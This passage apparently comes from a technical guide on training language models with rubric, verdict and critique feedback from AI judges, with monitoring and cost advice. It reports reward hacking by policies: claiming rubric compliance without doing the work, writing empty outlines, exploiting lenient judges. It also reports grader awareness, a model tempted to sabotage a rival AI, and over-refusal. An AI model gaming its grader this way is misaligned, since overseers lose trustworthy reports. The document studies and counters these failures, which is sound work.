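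With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the undeserved share of the credit that the policy newly earned rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In an audit of the untrained policy's medical responses, only 10.3% of the same judge's verdicts were false acceptances. That figure is a share of all verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 65%, which describes what training was teaching by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

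Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. The examples here apply them to the ankle answer:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some. An answer might mention blood thinners without sending anyone to a doctor.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated, as if "read the leaflet" were the warning.
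- In 29%, the judge accepted something related, such as a warning about stomach ulcers.

The first group is another reason to split compound criteria before training.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a 1-to-7 scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, in which 90% of the weight rewarded including something and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. People didn't compare the answers either, though the three models agreed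 on the direction of every change.

Sometimes the policy earns credit just by claiming to have done the work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a policy on answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. They then trained the policy with rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B. When asked to derive a physics formula, the policy described a derivation it never gave and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of the responses.

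The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it to ignore claims of compliance and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and to 0.40 after software checked the quotations. The judge could evidently recognize most of the empty answers when told what to look for. The score of a policy that had instead learned from the teacher's token probabilities on its own responses barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

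Removing the cause of one exploit can expose another. In a second run, the teacher's instructions no longer mentioned maximizing the score. The policy then learned to write outlines with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" but no actual example. Regrading lowered that run's score from 0.68 to 0.36.

### Rubric dropout and a precision objective

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make individual criteria harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

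Dropping criteria makes the reward noisier for a response whose lead depends on a single criterion. Let *f* be the share of criteria dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion *k*, and $\delta_{k,i}$ how far response *i*'s verdict on that criterion is from the group's average. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage has an average of (1 − *f*) times its usual value and a variance of

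$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose *f* is 0.5 and two responses are each 4 points ahead of their group. The first leads by 4 points on one criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four. Both still lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The hope is that the policy learns a trick that raises the score on one criterion more slowly than it learns a general improvement.

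Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked the model every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When no criteria were dropped, the score Sonnet gave it on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropping half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science questions, it raised the average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

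Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Stopping at the peak would have been better than either, since the peaks were 31.2% and 67.5% even without dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a trainer who can't tell when to stop. Each condition had only one run. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because at least one copy usually remains. With *f* at 0.5, three copies of a criterion are all dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block solves this and improved results further.

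Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address what the rubric leaves out. They keep the usual weighted share of satisfied criteria, which they call recall, and add a measure of how much of the response deserves to be there. A grader splits the response into units of about a sentence and decides whether each is correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it gives each criterion one point of credit, which the sentences that address it must share. If three sentences repeat the warning about blood thinners, each gets a third of a point. Precision is the share of units that are both correct and necessary, and the reward combines the two:

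$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With β = 1, a padded answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 earns 0.45, and a tighter answer with 0.6 on both earns 0.60. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against the untrained model |
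|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Recall, with "necessary" and "correct" added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Recall and precision, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

Training on recall alone made the answers nearly four times as long. Adding two general criteria to the rubric hardly helped, so the gain came from checking the response piece by piece. A simple pairwise preference reward won almost as often as the combined reward. However, the pairwise reward resembles the test, because both compare a response with the untrained model's. It also covered fewer of the rubric's criteria.

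The two remedies address different problems, and their results aren't directly comparable. Dropout needs no extra judgments and limits what the policy gains from an error on any one criterion, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. The tests of dropout also relied on rubrics, so they can't show whether answers became padded. The precision objective does penalize padding and false statements, but it requires more judging and adds a new grader that the policy can exploit. On 40 responses, that grader's decisions about necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority of three frontier models. Training runs with the precision objective also lasted only about 290 steps, so we don't know how well it resists longer optimization. If the policy is getting credit it doesn't deserve, a trainer could start with dropout and a better judge. If the credit is deserved but the answers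 are getting worse, the precision objective is the better choice.

### A monitoring routine

A trainer can't tell from the training logs whether a judge is still sound. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, responses and rewards looks statistically the same whether every accepted response is right or some are wrong, so the trainer needs evidence from outside the reward. In their experiments, correcting the training with correctness labels for only some of the accepted responses reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

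The cheapest outside evidence is a second judge, preferably stronger and from another model family. Every 20 to 50 steps, both judges grade the current policy's answers to a few hundred held-out prompts. Suppose training grades 1,024 responses per step, and the second judge costs 20 times as much per judgment, roughly the price gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. Grading 300 responses every 20 steps then adds 29% to the cost of judging, and every 50 steps adds 12%. The second judge should grade once with the rubric and once without it, because the combination helps to locate the problem:

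| Training judge | Second judge, with rubric | Second judge, without rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is improving |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the judge |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric leaves something out |

The direction of each curve matters more than the gap between them, because a judge that is lenient by a constant amount raises its curve without changing its direction.

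Two judges can share an error, so people should also label some responses. The fixed set of labeled responses from the original audit can show whether the judge has changed, but detecting a new weakness that the policy has found in the judge requires fresh labels on responses the judge has just accepted. If people find no errors among 100 of these responses, the true error rate among them is probably below 3%. If the judge gives ratings, people should check the responses with the highest scores.

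Tracking tie rates takes no extra effort. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses earned full marks in 41% of groups by step 600. A rise in such groups may mean that the policy has mastered those prompts or that it has found something the judge always accepts, and the fresh labels show which. Stable tie rates don't prove safety, because quality can change without changing the verdicts.

A person should read samples at every check, especially the highest-reward responses and those on which the judges disagree most. Warning signs include responses getting longer, repeated openings and remarks about the answer's own quality. Once a reader spots a pattern, software can count how often it appears in responses from earlier checkpoints, and the judge can regrade those responses with instructions to ignore it.

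The trainer should set the stopping rule before the run. Ye and Benton collected 100 expert judgments every 50 steps and stopped when the expert's score had fallen by at least one standard deviation. With 100 responses per check and a standard deviation of 10 points between responses, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 1.4 points. Using the same prompts every time reduces that error, and waiting for a second low check avoids stopping because of one unlucky sample. After stopping, the trainer should go back to the best checkpoint, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse.

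Mahmoud and colleagues propose an additional stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses when given the rubric, and the software measures how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that peak. But the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

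After stopping, the trainer updates the grader with new judgments of the current policy's responses, including the exploits that readers found, and repeats the audit before training resumes. The update makes old and new rewards incomparable, so the trainer has to use the second judge and the human labels to compare the policy before and after it. If the policy over-optimizes against each updated grader within a few hundred steps, as it did with the scores-only proxy, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. The trainer should then change what the grader learns from, for example by collecting critiques instead of scores.

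## Matching the form of feedback to the task

Nobody has tested a general rule for choosing between ratings, verdicts and critiques. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, lists the match between feedback, task and budget as underexplored. It also analyzed a dataset in which people gave preferences, scores and comments on the same responses. One person's preference carried most of the information about which response the majority preferred, while the comments helped predict how strong the preference was. The survey concludes that the most informative form depends on the trainer's objective. The procedure below therefore gives reasoned defaults, and a trainer should check each answer on a small sample.

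### Five questions in order

1. Is there a checkable answer? If so, software checks it, and the judge handles only what software can't.
2. Can quality be split into criteria? If so, the judge gives a verdict on each one, or a rating where a criterion comes in degrees. If not, the judge compares or rates whole responses.
3. Does the policy ever succeed? If nearly every response fails, one verdict per response teaches nothing, and the trainer needs partial credit, easier prompts or corrected responses.
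4. Can the judge locate faults? If so, critiques are worth trying on the prompts where the policy fails. If not, the trainer stays with verdicts or ratings.
5. Can the policy use an explanation? If it revises better with critiques than without them, the trainer can train on the revisions. If not, critiques may still help to train the judge.

The question of whether an answer can be checked applies to parts of a response as well as to the whole. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns each criterion to either code or a judge. The code has to check a value taken from the response, not an opinion about the response. For the ankle answer, a model could extract "400 mg" and code could compare it with the permitted range. If the model instead reported that the dose was correct, the code would only be repeating the model's judgment.

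It is harder to tell whether quality can be split into separate criteria, because someone can write a list of criteria for almost any task. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practicing attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks, which language models had written at three intended levels of quality. The ranking from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric scores had one of only 0.150. The high figure depends on combining about 51 comparisons per task, since a single comparison matched the intended order only 67% of the time. Comparison is not always better, though, and *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, cites a test on US exams in which a pairwise judge that had the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

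*SoK* also describes an AI judge that had an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The AI judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Detailed criteria therefore don't guarantee that a judge will catch a fundamental error. One precaution is to fail the whole response if it doesn't meet certain criteria, as suggested earlier for a wrong dose.

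Poor criteria can make an AI judge less accurate than having none. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, report that carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. A trainer can test a rubric by having people choose the better response in each of several pairs without seeing the rubric. If the responses they reject often score higher under the rubric, it is missing something that matters to them.

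### Critiques need information that the policy lacks

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the last two questions in *Seq@K*. They gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure, and compared the results with five independent attempts. The models' weights never changed, so this is evidence about feedback given while a model is being used, not during training.

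One of their benchmarks, DKR, tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, and each answer must meet a list of requirements. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and measured how many its best later attempt fixed. The figures combine five models with 30 tasks each:

| What the model received | Failed requirements fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
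| Its earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique written with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critic without the rubric was no more useful than another try. Style alone doesn't explain the difference, because for three of the models both kinds of critique consisted of probing questions, and the rubric still raised the repair rate from between 31% and 44% to between 70% and 75%. The critic with the rubric had a large advantage, though, because the rubric listed what the grader would check and the critic could hint at it. Such hints are legitimate in training, but the policy then has to learn to meet the requirements without them.

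Bare notices of failure worked better in coding, at least for one strong model. Each figure is the share of problems solved within five attempts:

| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Notice of failure | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
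| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |

Feedback that is enough for one policy can be useless for another. Sonnet gained 17 to 26 points from the notice alone, presumably because it could reread its code and work out what was wrong. Qwen3 Coder Flash gained almost nothing, and 48% of its revisions were exact copies of the previous attempt.

A policy can also follow a critique and still fail. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 44% of 842 revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. On DKR, many revisions that addressed everything failed because they broke a requirement that had passed before. In one task, GPT-5.2 went from four failed requirements to one over four attempts, but its fifth attempt fixed the last failure and broke a requirement it had fixed earlier. A trainer who rewards revisions should therefore grade them on the whole rubric,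 not just on the fault raised in the critique.

The quality of the critic also matters. Tayal and colleagues conclude that using models trained specifically to write critiques consistently works better than the common practice of using one model as both policy and critic.

### How much detail to include

More explanation can do harm once a critique has identified the fault and the fix. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate parliamentary speeches and revise the translations after feedback. Another model wrote a short and a long version of each piece of feedback. Both were meant to keep the score, the main problem and the recommendation, but the short version dropped supporting detail and was less than half as long as the original.

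The short feedback led to better revisions than the long feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. The average quality score, from an automatic metric that runs to 100, was 83.30 after short feedback and 80.67 after long feedback. But the original translations had averaged 83.46, so even short feedback brought no improvement. On a smaller sample, asking for a second version without feedback raised the score by 0.39. The gap between short and long feedback was smaller, at 1.15 points, when the judges wrote both themselves, but that test used a different mix of models and languages.

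These results are compatible with the finding of Don-Yehiya and colleagues that more detailed feedback fixed more errors, because the detail added in that study was the fix itself. In the translation study, both versions of the feedback contained a recommendation. The mistakes in the Don-Yehiya study were also planted, so there was always something to fix, whereas many of the translations were already good and unnecessary edits made them worse. The original feedback raised quality by 3.29 points for German to Chinese, where the first translations were poor, and lowered it by 5.01 points for English to Spanish.

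No people rated the revisions, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the exact differences may not carry over to other policies. Still, asking the judge for one fault, its location and its correction is a sensible default. The trainer should always include in the comparison a second attempt made without feedback, and keep the original when the revision is no better.

### Assigning feedback by uncertainty

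Yu, Lin and colleagues, in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), propose a simpler rule based on how uncertain the policy is. They had Vicuna-7B answer 30,000 prompts in question answering, dialogue and summarization. They then divided the prompts into three equal groups by *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable the model found the wording of its own answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave each group different feedback:

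- For low uncertainty, it wrote a critique, and Vicuna revised its own answer.
- For medium uncertainty, it rewrote the answer itself, which Yu and colleagues call refinement.
- For high uncertainty, it chose the better of two answers by Vicuna.

All three kinds of feedback became pairs of a better and a worse answer for training.

Their argument for this assignment uses information gain. Let *p* be the probability with which the policy favors the better answer in a pair, and *p*\* the same probability for an ideal policy, which they construct from a reward model's scores. With *h* as the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, the gain is

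$$\text{IG} = h(p) - h(p^*)$$

On 500 sample prompts, critiques had a slightly higher gain than the other forms of feedback at low uncertainty, refinements had the highest gain at medium uncertainty, and preferences had the highest gain at high uncertainty.

The formula has a flaw, which shows up when the policy is confidently wrong. The table compares the gain with the KL divergence between the policy's preference and the ideal one:

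| Policy favors the better answer | Ideal policy favors it | Gain by the formula | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 12% | 50% | −0.47 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 12% | 88% | 0 bits | 2.18 bits |

In the last row, the policy has to reverse its preference completely, but the formula gives a gain of zero because the policy is equally certain before and after. Yu and colleagues use only one ideal policy, whereas the usual version of information gain averages over many possible ones, which prevents negative values.

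The method still worked. Vicuna scored 1.01 on the reward model's scale after direct preference optimization with mixed feedback, compared with 0.80 with preferences alone and 0.72 with feedback assigned at random. This measure is biased towards the method, because the same reward model had defined the ideal policy. But six researchers who compared answers also preferred those from mixed training to those from preferences alone, by 51% to 19%.

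The other five ways of assigning the three kinds of feedback scored between 0.67 and 0.89. The two worst both used critiques for the high-uncertainty group, and the same two were worst with another training method. A likely reason is that Vicuna couldn't revise answers to prompts it found hard, while GPT-3.5-Turbo could rewrite them. This is a reason to check whether the policy can use an explanation, but not to adopt a fixed rule based on perplexity. Vicuna and GPT-3.5-Turbo are several generations old, and a current policy may revise hard answers well. The policy never trained on the text of the critiques, so the study compares ways of producing better answers, not ways of learning from text.

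### Choices for five tasks

| Task | Form to start with | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or code | Pass or fail from a checker, with written feedback on problems the policy keeps failing | Wrong programs pass weak tests | Strong, from many training runs with known answers |
| Rule-following and refusals | A verdict on each rule, from code where possible, and one on needless refusal | The policy refuses too much or only claims to comply | Moderate for rules, thin for refusals |
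| Long medical or research answers | Weighted verdicts or ratings on criteria, a veto for dangerous errors and a check for padding | Answers satisfy the rubric but get longer and less accurate | Good for using criteria, weak on ratings against verdicts |
| Creative writing | Comparisons within a response group, or ratings | The policy repeats whatever the judge likes | A few runs, mostly graded by AI judges |
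| Honesty and other traits of character | Examples that explain their reasons, with verdicts on specific conduct | Good conduct only in situations like those in training | Mainly one laboratory's results |

In code, error messages take almost no effort to obtain and are usually accurate, and models trained on them with SDPO learned more than models trained on verdicts with GRPO. Reliable written feedback is harder to get in mathematics. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* gives the policy the right answer to a mathematics problem instead of critiques of individual steps, because accurate critiques are difficult to write. For rules that code can check, such as a limit on the number of different words, it states the result of the check in a sentence.

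*Autorubric* (2026) tested verdicts on rule-following using 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each. Training raised the average score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and the number of perfect responses from 21 to 30. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 81 prompts, so the true gain may be smaller.

Refusals need at least two verdicts, one on whether the policy should have declined and one on its stated reason. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, a fitness coach for women had to refuse a user because of the user's gender. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in all five attempts, but each time it cited the user's netball team as the reason. The training prompts should also include many ordinary requests. Otherwise, a policy can get a perfect score by refusing everything, much like the policy described earlier that invented usage policies.

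For long answers, Seq@K suggests that critiques are more promising in medicine than in research reports. With the best form of written feedback for each model, 50% to 80% of medical answers passed within five attempts, compared with 7% to 27% of research reports. With independent attempts, at most 7.5% of medical answers and 3.3% of reports passed. A medical answer needed 75% of the points to pass, whereas a report had to meet every mandatory criterion. When the judge was capable, training on ratings of each criterion produced slightly better policies than training on verdicts.

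The right form of feedback can also change during training. Chen and colleagues point out that rubrics separate poor responses from acceptable ones better than they separate good ones from excellent ones. Once most responses in a group meet nearly every criterion, comparing them with each other may provide more signal.

Written criteria often fail to separate good creative writing from dull writing, because a competent but dull story meets most criteria that anyone could write down. If a trained grader supplies ratings, Ye and Benton's results favor training it on critiques rather than scores alone. Chen and colleagues describe a method that counts a response's errors instead of its merits, arguing that faults are easier to list when many answers would be good.

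Honesty is difficult to assess because a judge that reads only the response can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. A judge that also sees the output of a test can reliably check narrower behavior, such as whether the policy admitted that the test had failed. A high score on such checks doesn't prove that the policy is honest elsewhere.

### What laboratories report

Laboratories describe the values they train for in more detail than the feedback they use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic intends for its models and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) names the same document as the goal of later training and mentions workers who select preferred responses, but its description of the training process doesn't specify what form any feedback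 from models took. The card also reports that *grader awareness*, the model's awareness that its work will be graded, increased during training and was lower in deployment. This is a particular concern for character traits, because a model might behave well only when it expects a grade.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* contains the most relevant comparison. Researchers wanted Claude to stop misbehaving in test scenarios that tempted it, for example, to sabotage a competing AI. They sampled responses to similar scenarios and trained only on those in which the model resisted. This pass-or-fail filter reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

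The comparison favors adding text over selection alone, but it doesn't test a judge's critiques, because the added text was part of the example the model learned to copy. Training on a different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data and better results on a broader test of conduct. In another experiment, models that were better aligned when reinforcement learning began stayed ahead throughout. A trainer working on character should therefore start with good examples and the reasons behind them, then use verdicts to catch specific failures.

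StepFun and Nvidia have published more about how their judges work, including the yes-or-no criteria and principles described earlier.

### A choice with costs

Suppose a trainer wants better answers to health questions like the one about the ankle. Training will run for 300 steps with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question, for a total of 153,600 responses. Each question has an average of 7.5 criteria. The judge is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The token counts below, and the pilot results that follow, are invented:

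| Form of feedback | Judge calls | Tokens in and out per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per response | 153,600 | 1,500 and 5 | $1,874 |
| One rating per response, with the rubric and a short reason | 153,600 | 1,800 and 200 | $3,441 |
| All criteria in one call | 153,600 | 1,800 and 75 | $2,673 |
| A separate call for each criterion | 1,152,000 | 1,500 and 5 | $14,054 |
| Comparison of every pair in a group | 537,600 | 2,500 and 5 | $10,860 |

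These prices assume that the judge answers immediately. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, each call would cost another four cents, which would add $6,144 to the single-call checklist and $46,080 to the separate calls.

The single verdict is the cheapest option but a poor choice here. In a pilot, only 3% of the policy's responses met every criterion, so every response would fail in 78% of groups. That would leave about 4,150 useful groups, at a cost of 45 cents each. With the checklist, each useful group would cost 15 cents if 8% of groups tie.

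The trainer then has to decide whether the judge can check all the criteria in one call or needs a separate call for each. Marking 1,200 pilot responses both ways costs $131, and if single calls work well enough, using them would save more than $11,000. If the two sets of verdicts rank the responses almost identically, and a comparison with trusted labels finds 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, the single-call checklist is the better choice.

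A smaller judge is available at a twentieth of the price, but it would need separate calls because small judges do worse with long lists, bringing the total to $703. If it makes the errors from the earlier audit, its factor 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.68, compared with 0.90 for Fable. Even if all the errors are random, training would need about 397 steps instead of 300. The small judge would save $1,743 on judging but require 97 more steps, so it is cheaper overall only if a training step costs less than $18. If the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, extra steps make the problem worse. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but notes that rewards based on rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. The medical policy that lost a quarter of its gain with GPT-4o-mini as judge is a reason to pay for the better judge here.

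Adding critiques costs little if the trainer limits them to groups in which no response is acceptable. Suppose that is 20% of groups, or 3,840. Writing one critique for each, with 1,800 input tokens and 300 output tokens, costs $101, and grading one revision for each costs another $67. In a pilot with 200 such failures, 21% of revisions with a critique are acceptable, compared with 8% of second attempts without feedback, a difference of 13 points with a 95% interval of about 6 to 20. Over the whole run, the critiques would produce about 500 additional acceptable answers at roughly 20 cents each, so the trainer should include them. If the difference had been close to zero, the trainer could have used second attempts without feedback and saved the $101.
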